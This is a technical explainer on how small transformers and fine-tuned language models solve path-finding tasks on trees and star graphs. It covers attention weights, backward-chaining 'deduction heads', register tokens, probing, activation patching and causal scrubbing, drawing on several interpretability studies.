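# Attention patterns in multi-step path tasks and what they show about how a transformer finds its target

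## Attention, path tasks and the ways a model's focus can shift

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of symbols and predict the next one. Attention heads in a transformer move information between positions in the sequence, and each head assigns weights that set how much information a position takes from each of the others. Researchers can read these weights directly, so it is tempting to treat them as a record of how the model reached its answer.

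Path-finding is a convenient setting for studying attention because the experimenter knows the correct route in advance and can check whether attention falls on it. The prompt describes a graph and names a start and a goal, and the model has to produce the route between them. In several experiments, attention does fall on the correct route, often on one step after another. It is harder to infer from this pattern how the model computes the route, and most of the detailed evidence comes from small models trained only on path-finding.

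### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In most path experiments, each token is the name of a single node, rather than a word or part of a word as in an ordinary language model. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer contains one or more attention heads and usually a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Every layer adds its output to the existing vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token,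 and then converts the scores into probabilities.

The attention formula goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A head multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ by three learned matrices. This yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

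$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key and the sum runs over every position that $i$ may draw on. The exponentials and the division together form the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Long vectors tend to have large dot products, and large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small for training to work well. Hence the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Take $d_k = 64$, the value Vaswani and colleagues used, and three positions with raw scores of 16, 0 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives 2, 0 and 0, so the first position receives a weight of about 0.79. Without the division it would receive more than 0.999999.

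The weights then determine what the head writes. It averages the value vectors in proportion to their weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

This output joins the residual stream at position $i$.

In an attention head, the QK circuit (the query and key matrices) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (the value and output matrices) determines what it writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which a model runs twice, the second time with its attention patterns frozen from the first run. In the models they studied, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Those models had at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, so the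 result does not fully carry over to larger models.

This distinction matters for path tasks. Suppose a prompt contains the edge D-F as two adjacent tokens, and an early layer has copied D into the vector at F. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) includes this step in a theoretical construction whose first layer only copies information from the preceding token. A later head's QK circuit can then match the F stored at that position while its OV circuit writes the D. A plot of the head's attention weights would show a bright cell at F, although the information that moved was D. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) calls heads that work this way deduction heads.

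Most language models also apply a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so that its weight becomes zero. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token directly from the input. The path models in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) use no mask, because the edges arrive in random order and it helps if each token can attend to any other.

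### The path task and the difficulty of its first step

Brinkmann and colleagues gave their model a shuffled list of edges, each written as a pair of tokens, followed by the goal and then the start. The model had to output the nodes on the route from start to goal. Shuffling the edges kept the model from using their order as a shortcut. Each graph was a random binary tree with 16 nodes, and the goal was always a leaf. The model had six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the complete correct route for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

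Other studies vary the input format and the required answer. Ma and Sojoudi add an opening marker, a marker after each edge and a marker that begins the reasoning. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) includes a layout in which the query comes before the graph. This order matters because, under a causal mask, what the model computes at the edge tokens can depend on the goal only if the goal comes before the edge list. The required answer may be the whole route, the next node alone, or, in Ma and Sojoudi's study, the full trace of a search that enters dead ends and backs out of them.

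A small graph will serve as the running example. It has six edges, A-B, A-C, B-D, C-E, D-F and E-G; the start is A and the goal is F. One possible prompt, without separators, is

C E B D A C D F E G A B F A

where the last two tokens name the goal and the start. The correct path is A, B, D, F, so the model should write B, then D, then F.

Writing B is the hard step because two edges leave A and neither includes F. To choose between them, the model has to combine A-B, B-D and D-F in a single forward pass, one run through all its layers, before it has written anything. The steps after B are easy because only one edge leads onward from B and one from D. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* measures this difficulty as lookahead, which is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch from the start, whichever is smaller. The wrong branch counts because a search that has followed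 every wrong branch to its end can identify the correct path by elimination. In the running example both lengths are 3, so the lookahead is 3.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed that training can fail badly at this fork. They used star-shaped graphs, in which $d$ chains leave a central start node and the goal is at the end of one chain. The running example is such a graph with $d = 2$. They trained a small GPT model from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs, until each model fitted its training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right route about $1/d$ of the time, the same rate as picking a chain at random.

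To locate the failure, Bachmann and Nagarajan inserted a random neighbour of the start as the first step and let the models continue. On almost all graphs, the models followed that chain to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. They attribute this to teacher-forcing, the standard training procedure in which a model receives the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each later one. Given B, the model can predict D from one edge without any search. This shortcut soon fits every node except the first, which alone provides too weak a training signal to learn the search. If the search needs $l$ sub-steps, the prediction doesn't improve until all of them are right. When the models instead wrote the route backward from the goal, where each node has only one predecessor, even those trained from scratch learned the task.

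*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the same failure when the graph is given in the prompt. The model picks the first node at random, then follows the edges correctly. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) treats it as an open question whether standard training can teach the star task to a standard model. Changing the training objective can help. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), only the model that was also trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy on stars with five chains of length five. Models trained to predict several tokens at once did not.

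The 99.7% reported by Brinkmann and colleagues seems to conflict with this, since they also used next-token training. The training data probably explains the difference. In a random tree, forks lie at many distances from the goal, so a model can learn to choose correctly at the near ones first. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs, the only fork is always a full chain's length from the goal. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* gives some support for this explanation. Its models, which all had the same architecture, failed at longer searches when trained on graphs that rarely required them, but reached nearly perfect accuracy when trained on an even spread of lookaheads. A model trained on stars with varying numbers and lengths of chains still did reasonably well when tested on evenly spread lookaheads. These models had no causal mask and predicted only the next node, so the comparison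 is indirect.

### What it can mean for focus to shift

An attention weight links one position to another within a particular layer and head. The claim that a model's focus shifts toward the goal is therefore ambiguous unless we say which of these changes. Published accounts use this phrase, or similar ones, for changes across layers, prompt positions and generated tokens.

*Over layers.* At a fixed position, such as the last token of the prompt (the A that names the start), heads in successive layers can attend to different edges. In the running example, the heaviest weight might fall on D-F in layer 2, on B-D in layer 3 and on A-B in layer 4. These operations happen in order, since each layer uses the output of earlier layers, but the whole sequence takes place within one prediction. Brinkmann and colleagues plotted attention this way for three positions of a single input. The sequence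 began from the goal at the final position and from different nodes at the other two, so a statement about "layer 3" is incomplete without a position. Layers and steps also don't have to match one to one. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with $k \geq 3$ layers can look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, or nine steps for six layers. Their theorem concerns what such a network can express, and a trained one may do something else.

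*Over prompt positions.* A single head's weights can also be compared across tokens. An attention map shows each token's weights as a row, from the first token at the top to the last at the bottom. Vaswani and colleagues compute attention for all positions at once, as one matrix operation, so the rows within a layer do not show the model working through the prompt in order. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) lists this absence of sequential processing among the method's advantages. The rows differ because the tokens differ and because the mask lets later tokens attend to more of the prompt. In the running example, F appears as the goal only after the edge list, so the goal cannot be the reason if the token D in the edge D-F attends more to B-D than to C-E.

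Attention can shift over time as a model writes its answer. The model produces B, appends it to the input, runs again to produce D, and so on. Each run has a new final position, and attention can change from one run to the next. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports this in distilled DeepSeek R1 models, which write out their reasoning before the answer. In selected heads, attention moved along the earlier reasoning tokens as the answer grew, forming a slope on the attention map. The plots cover only one head per model and three mathematics problems, so they don't show how common this movement is.

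In path tasks, shifts in attention as the model writes each token are the easiest kind to find but the weakest evidence of search. A model that has learned only to follow edges will attend to B-D after writing B and to D-F after writing D. If someone inserted C into the answer, it would follow C-E and E-G in the same way. Attention before the first step is more informative because the answer is still empty and the model has no chain to continue.

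### Path share and its baseline

Path share puts a number on a head's focus, which makes statements about focus easier to compare. It is the total attention weight on tokens of the correct path, and the baseline is the total that uniform attention would give. In the running example, three of the six edges lie on the path, so a head that spread its weight evenly over the edge list would have a path share of 0.5.

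Suppose a head at the final position puts 0.50 of its attention on D-F, 0.25 on B-D, 0.10 on A-B, and 0.05 on each of the three remaining edges. Its path share is 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.85, or 1.7 times the baseline.

The result depends on which tokens count as part of the path. The baseline of 0.5 includes a token only if its edge is on the path. Counting by node name would also include the A in A-C and raise the baseline to 7 of 12 tokens, or 0.58. Adding the goal and start tokens would raise it further, to 9 of 14, or 0.64. A head may also put much of its attention outside the edge list, on an attention sink, which is a token that receives weight regardless of its meaning. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) finds that such sinks heavily dilute the graph structure in the attention maps of pretrained models. If the invented head put 0.60 on a sink and divided the remaining 0.40 as before, its raw path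 share would be 0.34. Rescaling the edge weights to sum to 1 would restore the 0.85.

Under a causal mask, the baseline also changes along the prompt. In the order given above, the edges are C-E, B-D, A-C, D-F, E-G and A-B. After each edge, the proportion of path edges among those listed so far is 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.50. The share of attention on path edges would rise and fall this way even for a head that attends uniformly. Text length has a similar effect in language models. *From Reasoning to Answer* notes that some early-layer heads gave the reasoning text a large total weight mainly because there was so much of it.

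A high path share means little unless it is averaged over many graphs. Brinkmann and colleagues observed that the heads in their model placed nearly all their weight on one token, and a head like that would score 1.0 on half of all prompts like the running example even if it picked an edge at random. Path share also doesn't measure order. The head that moves from D-F to B-D to A-B over three layers scores 1.0 throughout, as does one that stays on D-F. A rising path share shows narrowing, but showing movement along the path requires the weights for each edge.

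*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison with chance, using attribution instead of attention. Attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The paper examines models that generate text by refining a whole passage in repeated steps, and tests them on questions that require several linked facts. In 286 successful answers, positive attribution on the correct chain of facts was well above a baseline of random edges. But attribution was just as concentrated on the correct chain in the 69 failures. If attention behaves similarly, a high path share alone will not show that a model has found the route.

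### Probing, patching and scrubbing

Path share describes an attention pattern but doesn't show whether the model's output depends on it. Researchers use three further methods to test this, and Brinkmann and colleagues apply all three.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a given fact from a model's internal vectors. For the edge A-B, a probe can test whether the vector at B also encodes A. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information, though later layers may never use it.

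Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding vector from a run on another input and measures the change in the output. In the running example, one could run the prompt with G as the goal, insert the final-position vector from a run with F as the goal, and check whether B's logit rises relative to C's.

Causal scrubbing tests a specific hypothesis about what a vector represents. The researcher swaps the vector for one from a different input where, according to the hypothesis, it should represent the same thing, and then measures how much of the model's performance survives. Brinkmann and colleagues express the result as

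$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, for the model after the swap, for uniform guessing and for the untouched model. A value near 1 means that the swap did almost no damage, as the hypothesis predicts.

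## Attention that traces the path backward from the goal, one layer at a time

In the running example, choosing between B and C is hard only for a model that works forward from A. A node in a tree can have several children but only one parent, so a model that starts at the goal has no choices to make. It goes from F to D, then to B, then to A. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that their tree model works backward in this way. They call the procedure backward chaining, a term from symbolic artificial intelligence, and find that the model climbs one edge per layer. At the final position, the attention weights in each successive layer fall on the next edge of the correct path, moving from the goal back to the start.

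Their model suits this kind of analysis because it has only 1.2 million parameters and a single head in each of its six layers, so everything that moves between positions within a layer moves through one attention pattern. Each node also has two tokens, one for when it is the source of an edge and one for when it is the target, so the token itself shows which role the node plays. Memorisation cannot explain the model's 99.7% accuracy on unseen trees, because the 150,000 training trees are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

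### Layer 1 copies the edges and the goal

Take the prompt from the running example again:

C E B D A C D F E G A B F A

The head in layer 1 attends from the target token of each edge to the token just before it and copies that token's identity. The position of F in the edge D-F then carries both F and D, and the position of D in B-D carries both D and B. The head also attends from the final position, which holds the start token A, to the goal and copies F.

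Brinkmann and colleagues checked this by combining the head's QK circuit with the model's position embeddings, the learned vectors that encode where a token stands in the prompt. For each target position, the highest score fell on the source position immediately before it, and from the goal onward, it fell on the goal's position. The head therefore attends by position rather than content. It prepares the search, but its pattern shows nothing about the route because it would look much the same for any tree.

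Linear probes support the copying account. The researchers trained each probe on 8,000 examples and tested it on another 8,000. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). A perfect score is 1.

| What the probe reads | Where it reads | F1 before layer 1 | F1 after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
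| The edge | Source token | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The edge | Target token | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The goal | Path position, such as the final token | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The score at the source token stays low because D comes before F in the edge D-F, and the causal mask stops any information about F from reaching D. The two perfect scores show that the information is present at the positions where the account requires it.

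### Layers 2 to 4 climb the tree

From layer 2 on, each head takes the node that the previous layer delivered to the final position, attends to the edge that ends at that node, and copies the edge's source. For the running example, the account predicts this sequence:

| Layer | Node that guides the head | Token with the most attention | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the head attends by position | F, the goal | F |
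| 2 | F | F in the edge D-F | D |
| 3 | D | D in the edge B-D | B |
| 4 | B | B in the edge A-B | A |

In layer 2, the head matches the F of D-F and writes the D that layer 1 stored there. Layer 3 repeats the operation with D and layer 4 with B. The chain has then reached the start without using the edges of the wrong branch (A-C, C-E and E-G).

The final position now holds A, B, D and F, and the model has to output B. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), Maltoni and Ferrara describe the rest of the process as reading the stored path from the top down, one node per generated token. Brinkmann and colleagues' experiments test whether each head fetches the right node, but they don't isolate the step that selects B from the four. After the model outputs B, it runs again with B at the final position, and the chain from F now needs only two edges.

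A network with $L$ layers can climb at most $L-1$ edges this way, because layer 1 uses its head for copying. With six layers, the limit is five edges. If the start is only four edges above the goal, layers 2 to 5 complete the climb and the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head. Paths longer than five edges are common enough to matter, since a path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges.

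### Deduction heads and induction heads

Brinkmann and colleagues coined the name "deduction head" by analogy with the induction head, a well-studied component of language models. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If A B occurred earlier in the text and A has just occurred again, it promotes B:

$$[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

A deduction head runs the same association in the other direction:

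$$[A][B] \ldots [B] \rightarrow [A]$$

The direction of the search matters at a fork. In the running example, C and B each follow an earlier A, so an induction head at the final A would find both, with nothing to favor one over the other. A deduction head that starts from F finds only D.

Induction heads and deduction heads both depend on an earlier head that copies each token one position forward. An induction head matches its query against the copied token, then writes the token originally at that position. A deduction head instead matches its query against the original token and writes the copied one. The two look the same in a plot of attention weights because both attend to the second token of the pair. Distinguishing them requires examining what the query contains and what the OV circuit writes.

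(Brinkmann and colleagues attribute their deduction heads to "K-composition", in which a head's keys depend on the output of an earlier head. That label fits the induction head. In the mechanism they describe, the earlier output supplies the query at the final position and the value at the edge, while the key comes from the target token itself.)

The matching rule has been confirmed directly only for layer 2, where the QK circuit pairs the goal with the target token of the same name. The feed-forward networks between layers make the same calculation intractable for layers 3 to 6, so the claim that the heads there do the same job rests mainly on an intervention.

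### Swapping a head's output between trees

Brinkmann and colleagues use causal scrubbing, the intervention introduced in the previous section, to test the hypothesis that the head in layer $\ell$ writes into the final position the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal. For layer 1 that is the goal itself, for layer 2 its parent, and so on. If the head writes nothing else important, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal.

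In the running example, layer 3 should write B, which is two edges above F. Suppose a second tree has the edges B-E and E-G and the goal G. The two trees have different goals and mostly different edges, but B is two edges above the goal in both. The researchers would take the layer-3 head's output on the second tree, substitute it into the run on the first, and measure the loss. If the head also carried information about F, or about which branch of the first tree was correct, the swap would raise the loss.

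For paths of up to $L-1$ edges, the swaps preserved close to 100% of the model's performance. This is much stronger evidence than the attention plots because the swaps test the heads' outputs and how the prediction depends on them. They also test the claim on many trees, while a plot shows only one.

On longer paths, only the heads in the first four layers still behave as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the heads in the last two layers, the model made confident wrong predictions. These can push the scrubbing score below zero, because a confident wrong answer is penalized more than a uniform guess. The heads in layers 5 and 6 therefore act as deduction heads on short paths but do something else on long ones, where the model also draws on partial routes stored in register tokens and on a rule of thumb about the current node's children. A label such as "deduction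 head" should state the range of inputs it covers.

As a visual check, Brinkmann and colleagues also cut off the last few layers and trained a linear map to predict the next node from the residual stream at that depth. They plotted the map's top predictions on the tree after each layer, so a reader can follow the path back from the goal. The plots cover four trees, with paths of length 5, 8, 10 and 13, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs.

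The researchers also limited their analysis to prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although training used shuffled edges. The running example lists its edges in a different order, which should make little difference at the final position because that position can attend to the entire list. The order does matter at earlier positions because of the causal mask, and preliminary observations suggested that the model uses similar mechanisms with different register tokens when the order changes.

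### A second training run

Brinkmann and colleagues say their findings are specific to their model. They cite earlier work in which small changes to a network's settings or starting weights led it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm. It therefore matters whether anyone has found backward chaining in another model.

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara studied two tasks, only one of which involves backward chaining. The other uses forward chaining in written steps, so it is not an independent case of attention tracing a path backward from the goal. Its prompt contains five implications such as A→B, and the model has to decide whether a further implication follows from them. The model starts from the premise and writes out the chain, using each implication to find the next, and then gives its verdict. A two-layer network without feed-forward parts learned this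 from 3,072 examples. Its heads put over 99% of their attention on the token needed to complete an implication or link it to the next.

For the tree task, Maltoni and Ferrara started from the code and data that Brinkmann and colleagues had released and used the same network dimensions, so their study is a check on the original result. They changed three things.

The released code scored accuracy token by token, and they required the entire path to be correct instead. In the released trees, wherever a parent lay off the main path, its child had a higher number than the parent. They removed this pattern because a model could use it to rule out nodes without following any edges. They also gave each node a single token in place of separate source and target tokens.

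The retrained model solved 99.9% of the trees. Maltoni and Ferrara report that it chains backward as Brinkmann and colleagues described, so neither the number bias nor the double vocabulary was responsible for the mechanism. However, Maltoni and Ferrara only inspected attention and decoded internal vectors. They did not repeat the swaps between trees, so the causal evidence still comes from the original model.

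They also trained the two-layer network on the tree task. If one layer copies and the other climbs, such a network can climb only one edge. When it wrote the path from root to leaf, it reached only 54% accuracy, even after 50 passes through the training data. When it wrote the path from leaf to root, climbing one edge per token, it reached 99.7% after two passes. These results fit the $L-1$ limit, but the network also lacked feed-forward layers, so depth may not be the only reason it failed on the root-to-leaf order.

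The training records support the idea that a model trained on random trees learns the forks near the goal first. After the first pass through the data, the model predicted nodes near the goal far more accurately than distant ones and could complete only very short paths. By the tenth pass, its accuracy was much more even across distances.

### Backward attention in star graphs

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports a case independent of the tree model. Its main analysis compares ordinary next-token training with training to predict two tokens at once, using a simplified transformer and star graphs with two chains. In the paper's example, the edges are 3-7, 6-0, 7-2 and 3-6, the start is 3 and the goal is 0. The model has to find 6, which it can do by attending to 6-0, the edge that ends at the goal. The paper calls this reverse reasoning.

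This is a single deduction step, so it can't show that a model chains steps together. The longer test, on stars with five chains and five-node paths, is more relevant. According to the paper, a standard transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer shows qualitatively identical attention patterns on that test.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) studied longer chains in more detail. It describes a star graph by $k$, the number of chains (which it calls branches) that leave the start, and $m$, the number of nodes on each chain, not counting the start. The running example has $k=2$ and $m=3$. The model outputs only the first node on the correct chain, so accuracy above chance requires some way of connecting that node to the goal. The paper excludes $m=2$ because the answer would then be the goal's neighbour.

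Their attention analysis concerns one kind of model, a transformer with eight layers, one head per layer and 1.6 million parameters. They trained a new copy from scratch on 100,000 graphs for each combination of $k$ and $m$. At $m=3$, the model solved the task perfectly with two to five chains but failed with ten. At $m=4$, it failed for every number of chains.

To measure focus, Xu and colleagues define a backtracking ratio:

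$$\text{BR} = \frac{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t \in \text{path}} a_t^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t \in \text{edges}} a_t^{(\ell)}}$$

Here $a_t^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight from the final token to token $t$ in layer $\ell$. The numerator sums the weights on edge tokens in the correct path, and the denominator sums the weights on all edge tokens. The ratio is the correct path's share of edge-token attention, pooled over layers. It excludes attention to separators and to the start and goal tokens. Since all chains are equally long, uniform attention gives a ratio of $1/k$.

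In the runs that failed at $m=4$, the ratio was almost exactly $1/k$, at 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for two, three, four, five and ten chains. In the successful runs with three or more chains, it was substantially higher than $1/k$. The attention maps also show order, which the ratio does not measure. With four and five chains, the final token attends to the goal in the shallower layers and to edges progressively nearer the start in the deeper ones. (One sentence in the main text reverses this layer order, but the appendix and the figure caption both give it as described here.) The maps of failed runs do not show this pattern.

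With two chains, as in the running example, the model solved the task perfectly at $m=3$, but its ratio was 0.50, the same as uniform attention would give, and its attention maps showed no discernible pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model follows one chain forward from the start and, if that chain does not end at the goal, picks the other by elimination. This is compatible with an average ratio of 0.50, since the chain it follows first would be the correct one half the time. But attention on any single graph should then concentrate on one chain, and the maps don't show that, so how the model solves this case remains unexplained.

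### What the contrast between success and failure supports

For three or more chains, the backward pattern appears in the runs that solve the task and not in the others. One explanation is that each layer retrieves the next node up the chain, and the model could not find the answer without these retrievals. Brinkmann and colleagues found a similar-looking pattern, and the swaps in their model showed that the prediction depends on the nodes the heads retrieve.

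But the contrast would also appear if the model identified the correct chain elsewhere and the final token then attended to it. In the prompts that Xu and colleagues used, the goal comes just before a closing marker, which is the final token whose attention they measured. The goal token can attend to the entire edge list, so a search could take place at its position, with only the result passed to the marker. The order of the layers is some evidence against this explanation, because if the chain had already been identified, there would be little need for the final token to attend to it one edge at a time from the goal upward. But the order doesn't rule the explanation out, and the paper reports no intervention on the attention weights.

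The failed and successful runs also differ in task size. Failed runs at $m=4$ had longer chains than successful runs at $m=3$, and the failed run at $m=3$ had twice as many chains as the largest successful one. During training, accuracy first rises to $1/k$, as the model learns to name any neighbour of the start, and in successful runs it later jumps abruptly to nearly 100%. Comparing attention maps from just before and just after that jump would hold the task fixed and show whether the pattern forms at the same time. A match in timing would still be only a correlation, and establishing cause would require disrupting the pattern in a trained model and checking whether its answers change.

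In the case with two chains, a model can solve the task even though its final token shows no trace of the path. A flat attention map therefore doesn't prove that a model isn't searching. This also applies to the failed runs, though their accuracy shows that whatever they computed didn't work on new graphs.

### Depth limits in small and large models

By the $L-1$ rule, an eight-layer network could climb seven edges. The models trained by Xu and colleagues stopped at $m=3$, and using 16 or 32 layers, adding heads, or widening the residual stream didn't help. The difficulty seems to be in learning the procedure rather than carrying it out. Each model saw graphs of only one depth, so, unlike the tree models, it had no short searches to learn from first.

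Another training method supports this explanation. Xu and colleagues first trained the same small network to write the path backward from the goal, then removed the written nodes one by one until only the answer remained. With two chains, the network then solved graphs up to $m=6$ in a single forward pass. With three or more, it still failed beyond $m=3$, so network size may also limit performance on wider graphs.

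Large pretrained models got somewhat further. The table gives the largest $m$ at which each model did significantly better than chance for at least one value of $k$.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest $m$ above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-million-parameter transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
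| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its figure may understate what it could achieve with training. The comparison across model sizes is also rough, because the amount of training data ranged from 100 graphs for GPT-4o to 10,000 for the smaller Qwen models.

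The limits vary irregularly with the number of chains. At $m=5$, Qwen 3-32B solved graphs with four and five chains almost perfectly but scored at chance with two, three and ten. At $m=4$, Qwen 3-8B failed only with two chains, the smallest graphs in that group. When a model solves larger graphs but fails on smaller ones, limited capacity is unlikely to be the reason, and randomness in training probably plays a part.

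Fine-tuned models could also handle deeper graphs than they could learn from. No model trained on graphs with $m=6$ or more beat chance, but the best models trained at $m=5$ stayed above chance up to $m=8$. When Xu and colleagues instead trained the language models to write out the backward path, the models learned the task within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even at $m=20$.

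The mistakes that fine-tuned models made beyond their training depth give an indirect hint of backward chaining. Many of the wrong answers were nodes further along the correct chain, such as D instead of B in the running example. These made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors but never appeared in models that had only learned to guess a neighbour of the start. A model that traced the path back from the goal and stopped too early would make this mistake, but so would one that identified the chain by other means and then picked the wrong node on it. The more capable models made proportionally fewer such errors, which Xu and colleagues suggest may be because they learn several strategies at once. The paper does not analyse attention in any of the language models, so their answers are its only evidence that they chain backward.

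## Attention that joins partial paths in parallel

Backward chaining at the final position adds one edge per layer after the first, so the number of layers limits how far it can reach. Suppose a path has eight edges and runs from the start, node 0, through nodes 1, 2, 3 and so on to the goal, node 8. In the six-layer model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, the chain would end at node 3, three edges short of the start. If node 0 has two children, the model can't tell from this chain which of them leads to node 3. Covering all eight edges this way would take nine layers.

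That limit holds for a single position, but a transformer applies every layer at every position. In path merging, the final position traces the path up from the goal while other positions trace paths up from other nodes, and a later layer can then join these partial paths. Small models trained on trees and on more general graphs appear to work this way, and a related pattern occurs in language models fine-tuned to track a changing arrangement of objects.

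### Register tokens in the tree model

The tree model does the extra climbing at register tokens, positions whose own content it doesn't need. These include separators such as commas and tokens whose information the model has already copied elsewhere.

In layer 1, each register token attends to a node in the prompt, which Brinkmann and colleagues call a subgoal, and copies it. The heads in layers 2 to 4 then climb from the subgoal, just as they climb from the goal at the final position. In the published examples, the registers lie at or near the end of the edge list. Most of them come before the goal, so the goal can't influence which subgoals those registers copy.

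The subgoals also depend only a little on the tree. Across 1,000 trees, each register position usually had the same node as its subgoal. Position 36, for example, usually attended to node 6. Brinkmann and colleagues trace this pattern to the QK circuit of layer 1, where the register's position embedding matches the embedding of one source token. A register switches to another node if its usual one appears only later in the prompt, or if that node is a leaf and so has no source token. Whether a register's partial path is useful therefore depends partly on chance.

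In a favourable case, six layers would cover the eight-edge path. After layer 4, the final position holds 8, 7, 6 and 5. One register started at 5 and holds 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another started at 2 and holds 2, 1 and 0. In layer 5, the final position attends to the first register and copies its route, which overlaps with the final position's own route at 5. In layer 6, it does the same with the second register and reaches 0.

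Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the registers hold such routes. Because the heads put nearly all their weight on one token, the attention patterns show which nodes each register should have collected. The researchers wrote each expected route as an adjacency matrix, a table that marks which pairs of nodes an edge connects, and trained a linear probe to predict it from the register's vector after layer 4. On 8,000 test examples, the probe reached an F1 score of 92.82%. Because the labels came from the attention patterns, this result mainly confirms that the heads copy what they attend to, and the model might still not use the stored routes to produce its answer.

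The researchers used activation patching to test that possibility. They chose trees with long paths, and points where the current node has several children, so that the model had to choose between them. After layer 4, they replaced the vectors at the register positions with those from another such tree and measured how far the logits moved away from the correct next node. They ran this ten times with 1,000 samples each. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and a minimal effect at five. Beyond five edges the effect was significant, so the registers begin to matter when the goal is too far away for the single chain to reach.

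Registers explain only part of how the model handles long paths. The heads in layers 5 and 6 also support a fallback that Brinkmann and colleagues call one-step lookahead, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. These heads attend to the target of every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its target and raises the logit of its source. For most nodes, the two effects roughly cancel. A leaf is never a source, so its logit falls. The logit of a child of the current node is not lowered, so it can only rise.

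In the six-edge tree from the earlier sections, this rule would raise both B and C at the start because neither is a leaf, so it would not help the model choose between them. It works better on long paths because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches, and many wrong turns are leaves. Probes for the current node's children scored 0% after layer 4, about 48% after layer 5 and 98% after layer 6, which suggests the model gathers this information late.

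A further scrubbing experiment tested the two mechanisms together. The researchers repeated their swaps between trees but left intact what the last two heads take from the registers and the edge targets. The model kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths. This supports the combined account, though it doesn't show how much each mechanism contributes. None of these experiments tests the joining step on its own. They show that the registers hold partial routes and that the answer depends on the registers. Joining those routes is the most natural way to connect the two findings.

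### Reachable sets that can double at every layer

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* proposes a version of path merging that runs at every node instead of at a few registers. The vector at each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from that node within some number of steps. In each layer, a node attends to another node at the edge of its own set, copies that node's set and adds it to its own. If both sets extend $k$ steps, the combined set extends $2k$. The model could also work in the other direction, storing the nodes from which each node can be reached.

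The table compares this with one-edge chaining on the eight-edge path, under the assumption that layer 1 reads the edges and every later layer doubles the sets.

| Layer | Last node added by one-edge chaining from the goal | Steps covered by each node's set under doubling | Furthest node in the set at node 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
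| 9 | 0 | complete | complete |

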